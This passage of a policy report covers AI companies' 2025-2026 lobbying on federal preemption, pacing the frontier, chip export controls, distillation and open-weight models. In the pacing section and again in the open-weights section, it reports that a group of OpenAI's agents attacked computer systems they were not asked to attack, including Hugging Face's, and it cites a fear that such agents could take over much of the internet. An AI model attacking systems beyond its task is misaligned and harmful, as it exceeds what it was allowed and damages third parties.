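Cimino said that Anthropic had always wanted any preemption of state law to be narrow and to come in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to rewrite the language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level.

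He compared the court procedure for blocking models to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and said the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law allows a judge to issue a temporary order without notifying the company, and that AI accidents may be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to stop a model before arguing the case.

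Anthropic had reason to fear that power. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). A requirement to go to court would guard against arbitrary orders, but the draft also favored the developer in the court's decision, which was not necessary for that purpose.

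Cimino said that the figures in the draft's risk thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The California law gives the draft limited support, because California uses its definition of catastrophic risk to decide what developers must assess and disclose, whereas the draft used the same figures to decide when a court could stop a model. The draft also required the risk to be "imminent", while the definition in Anthropic's own framework requires a "foreseeable and material" risk.

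### The draft against Anthropic's own condition

Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the draft bill represented the proposals in the framework, but the draft did not meet the framework's condition for overriding state laws. The framework calls for published standards for evaluators, while the draft let evaluators certify themselves. The framework lists an unfinished evaluation as grounds for intervention, but the draft allowed a court to block a model only over an imminent catastrophe. Under the framework, an agency would update its rules as AI advances, but according to Hashim, the draft did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

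Relying on the courts for enforcement and preserving state liability law were both consistent with the framework, which lists court enforcement as an option. But the condition refers to the strongest measures in the framework, and Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. A bill that omits parts of the framework can't justify preemption by matching it.

The draft would probably also have overridden the Massachusetts evaluation rules, if they passed, even though Anthropic was praising them as the strongest in the country. Cimino's promised changes would remove part of this contradiction. On December 7, Amodei said that his staff had written the text after requests from congressional offices and had gone beyond their task, and that he had not read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he acknowledged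 mistakes. His account makes a deliberate retreat by Anthropic's leadership less likely, but the company had supported the draft in October and urged Congress to act on its policies.

### Lobbying and election money

Meta spends far more than the others on federal lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives first-quarter totals of $7.1 million for Meta, $2.9 million for Google, $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter totals of $5.99 million for Meta, $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI.

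Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). These totals cover every federal issue, including defense contracts and export controls, so they don't show how much went to preemption.

The companies and their leaders have put much larger sums into elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give to candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group supports one national standard in place of differing state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave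 his own money, which links OpenAI to the group less directly than a company donation would.

Meta set up its own super PAC for California in August 2025 and another for other states a month later, and by February 2026 it had committed $65 million to these and two newer committees, The New York Times reported. Anthropic gave $20 million that February to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, and later gave another $20 million. The two gifts total more than ten times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

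### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. He claimed that Anthropic spread fear to win rules that would hurt startups. But the framework's high thresholds, like those in the state laws, would spare most startups. Anthropic's campaign also lost it goodwill at the White House, which a company interested only in profit would have had good reason to keep.

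Critics on the other side feared that the companies would write weak rules for themselves. During the moratorium fight, Tech Policy Press welcomed Amodei's op-ed but warned that it could lead to a federal standard that was written by the industry and overrode state laws. The leaked draft came close to being such a standard. OpenAI's blueprint is open to the same criticism because it would replace binding state laws with a system in which the government could never stop a release.

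Amodei's call in September for a slowdown raised the suspicion again. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown then could have preserved its lead. That is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic decide the details, but it doesn't make the dangers less real.

### The convergence of autumn 2026

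The push to slow down began with employees. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adopted the idea in September because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

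He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check the companies' promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second needs government help, partly because agreements between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law.

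Altman responded favorably. OpenAI had argued in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and on November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise only after developers had shown adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together.

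By then Amodei had written a second essay with principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The principles go well beyond the bill Anthropic had been circulating weeks before.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also supported having the ability to slow down, and he published his own proposals on international standards in July. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, but one of the comments supporting the employees' statement came from Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had named chief scientist of its superintelligence lab in 2025.

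Any federal law will now depend on a new Congress, after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may still move faster.

In the meantime, all four companies have accepted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated September 29. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence." Under the accord, the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors start.

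## Chip exports and open-weight models

The Commerce Department can change chip export rules without waiting for Congress, so the companies got decisions on chips sooner than on safety law. From May 2025 until late 2026, most of the chip decisions went against Anthropic's position.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. Earlier controls had covered China and a small group of other countries, but the new rule covered the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule governed how many advanced chips buyers could import, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on their purchases, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls. Companies had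 to comply from May 15, 2025.

On April 29, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule. It again wanted a lower limit on the orders middle-tier buyers could place without a license, and it asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces export controls. One of its requests would have loosened the rule by letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers buy more chips if their governments signed agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling.

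The next day, in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest. Nvidia had responded to the oddest examples but not to the more important claim, about shell companies in third countries. In December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

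Huang's more serious objection, which he made to members of Congress, was that the rule would force Nvidia to retreat from the rest of the world as it had from China. He said the Chinese company Huawei was already moving in. A group of Republican senators asked Trump to rescind the rule, warning of stalled investment and lost partnerships, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions* reported.

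OpenAI had asked for looser tiers, and Google for lighter burdens on cloud providers. The administration went further in May and withdrew the whole rule. Meta's known comments that spring did not cover the tiers.

### Selling the H200 to China

The next dispute was over chips that Nvidia wanted to sell directly to Chinese companies. The administration banned sales of the H20 in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July over Anthropic's objection. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip for training and running advanced models. That month Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Xi Jinping had admitted China was short of key technologies.

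The US Commerce Department began reviewing H200 export applications case by case in January 2026. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, but they had to pass through the United States on the way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The Commerce Department approved far more chips than Nvidia delivered. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 it had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In July a Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports were still "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter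 ending October 25, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them.

Nvidia gave no reason, but a likely one is that China was withholding approval to import the chips. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting approval. So for much of 2026, China's government limited these sales more than the US government did.

The US government has since tightened its own rules. On November 19 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Previously, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent time on one abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,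 with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. That exclusion should reduce the burden that companies like Google complained about in 2025. Oddly, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Congress may go further. Reports that Huang had been close to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset increased support for tighter controls, and on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, they would have these effects:

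- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as strong as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines.

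Together the bills cover almost everything Anthropic has asked for on chips. Axios reported that Anthropic lobbied on export controls in the second quarter of 2026, but the Nvidia scandal probably influenced Congress more. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't appear to have taken public positions on the H200 sales. OpenAI's silence is the most interesting, because in March 2025 it suggested a wider ban on text-generation chips that could have covered the H200.

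### Why Anthropic wants chip controls

Amodei summarized the argument in a post on Anthropic's website on July 27, 2026. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. If that continues, whoever has the most computing power can build the strongest models.

The argument also depends on China being unable to make enough good chips. Anthropic's 2025 comment cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came out free of defects, with no improvement in five years. Huawei's newer 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Chinese factories also can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Amodei concludes that China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips.

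Anthropic also cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese developers about threefold. At those rates, if both started with the same amount, the Americans would have more than four and a half times as much after three years. Epoch called one of the underlying estimates speculative.

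The most obvious objection is lost sales. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The lost revenue is real, but it is a weak reason to sell if the chips are as dangerous in Chinese hands as Amodei thinks.

A better objection is that export controls guarantee customers for Huawei and push China to build a stronger chip industry. This objection became weaker in 2026, when Beijing held back H200s that Washington had licensed. Beijing wanted to depend less on American technology, so selling more chips would probably not have kept China dependent.

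If extremely powerful AI arrives by 2027, as Anthropic expected, a lead of a few years matters more than who dominates the chip market in 2040. If such AI were decades away, China would have time to catch up in chipmaking, and Huang would have the better case. Progress in 2026 makes Anthropic's assumption look more reasonable than it did when the company filed its comment.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the hardest case for Anthropic to explain. It matched the best American models in several areas after almost four years of chip controls. Anthropic says Chinese companies smuggle chips and distill American models. That may well be true, but it makes the claim that the controls work hard to test, because Anthropic can credit the controls when Chinese models lag and blame smuggling or distillation when they catch up. A Chinese model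 clearly ahead of every American one would count against the claim, but none has appeared so far.

### Distillation

Distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so Amodei treats it as a partial way around the chip controls. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

OpenAI and Google share the concern. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that in April 2026 the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Anthropic bans the accounts it catches. But PPC Land notes that the copying often involves large numbers of fake accounts, which Anthropic frequently identifies only after they have collected a great deal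 of data. Amodei therefore wants the government to deter the copying. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

Theft is hard to separate from ordinary practice, such as Meta's distillation of its own model. Supporters of open models fear that if the government treats distillation as theft of intellectual property, it will end up restricting independently built models. Critics also say Anthropic is poorly placed to complain of theft, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it has little bearing on whether distillation undermines chip controls.

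### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

Export controls took Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026. The controls began with a warning from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, which told the administration it had found a way to get past the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Cybersecurity experts later wrote that other leading models had the same weakness.

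Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls on June 12. They barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Because they would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees too, the company shut off access for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick to say the order would take the models offline, and Lutnick told him this was the goal.

Government testers rejected Anthropic's first fixes and asked for more. The administration let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos in late June and lifted the remaining restrictions by July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release.

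### What each company releases

Meta made its fullest case for openness in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and said Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform as it had depended on Apple's. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta now releases both closed and open models, as OpenAI and Google do.

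| Company | Closed models | Open-weight models | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | None | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | GPT | gpt-oss, from August 2025 | Signed the weekend after publication |
| Google | Gemini | Gemma | Signed the weekend after publication |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Llama, Muse Glimmer | Signed on the first day |

Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model. Amodei's reason is that a developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, can't easily keep its safeguards in place and can't take it back.

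### The July 2026 open letter

Kimi K3 revived an argument inside the Trump administration about whether to restrict Chinese open models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and by August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

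The signatories asked the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They admitted that nobody can recall released weights. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation and said targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful copying.

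Amodei replied in a post on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because terrorists and hostile governments are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted chip controls, action on distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepted the signatories' approach to unlawful copying but rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to build and help defenders more than attackers.

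Both sides have good evidence for different dangers. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack, so it used open models it could run itself. This supports the signatories' position on cybersecurity. Amodei's example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defense would take years. Testing models before release, as he proposed, is a sensible way to find out which ones pose that danger. However, a test that developers must pass would in practice ban any open model that failed it.

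The June order against Anthropic also supports both arguments. Anthropic could withdraw Fable because its customers had no copies, whereas no one could withdraw Kimi K3. But everyone who relied on Fable lost it at once, and the signatories want businesses to be able to avoid such dependence.

### Public positions and private lobbying

Axios published two analyses that July with seemingly opposite conclusions. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* described the companies as aligned in Washington because both were warning policymakers about powerful open models. *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as the industry's most isolated leader because it was the only frontier developer that had refused to sign the letter.

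The first analysis covered what the companies told officials, and the second mostly covered their public stances and relationships. OpenAI could warn officials about Chinese models and still sign a letter against broad restrictions. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that OpenAI did not want the government deciding which models companies could offer. She doubted everyone's stated motives, including those of Nvidia, which gains chip customers when there are more open models.

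The New York Times later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organized against the restrictions because they feared the two companies would lock in their market position. The Times relied on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI replied that both open and closed models had a role. Anthropic declined to comment.

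Amodei's post is good evidence of Anthropic's public position, but it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists said in private. The Times had several sources, and The Information separately reported that the two companies were raising alarms about Chinese open models, so some private pressure is likely. But industry sources may work for competitors, and the summary does not specify which restrictions each company requested.

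The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic sought measures against particular Chinese companies, such as sanctions for distillation, without seeking a ban on open weights. According to PPC Land, an anonymous source told Axios that leading AI labs "or their allies" had proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. That claim would be harder to reconcile with Amodei's denial, but the source named no company, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was one of them.

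According to the Times, officials had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the industry protested, they set these ideas aside, at least temporarily, and turned to making American models more competitive.
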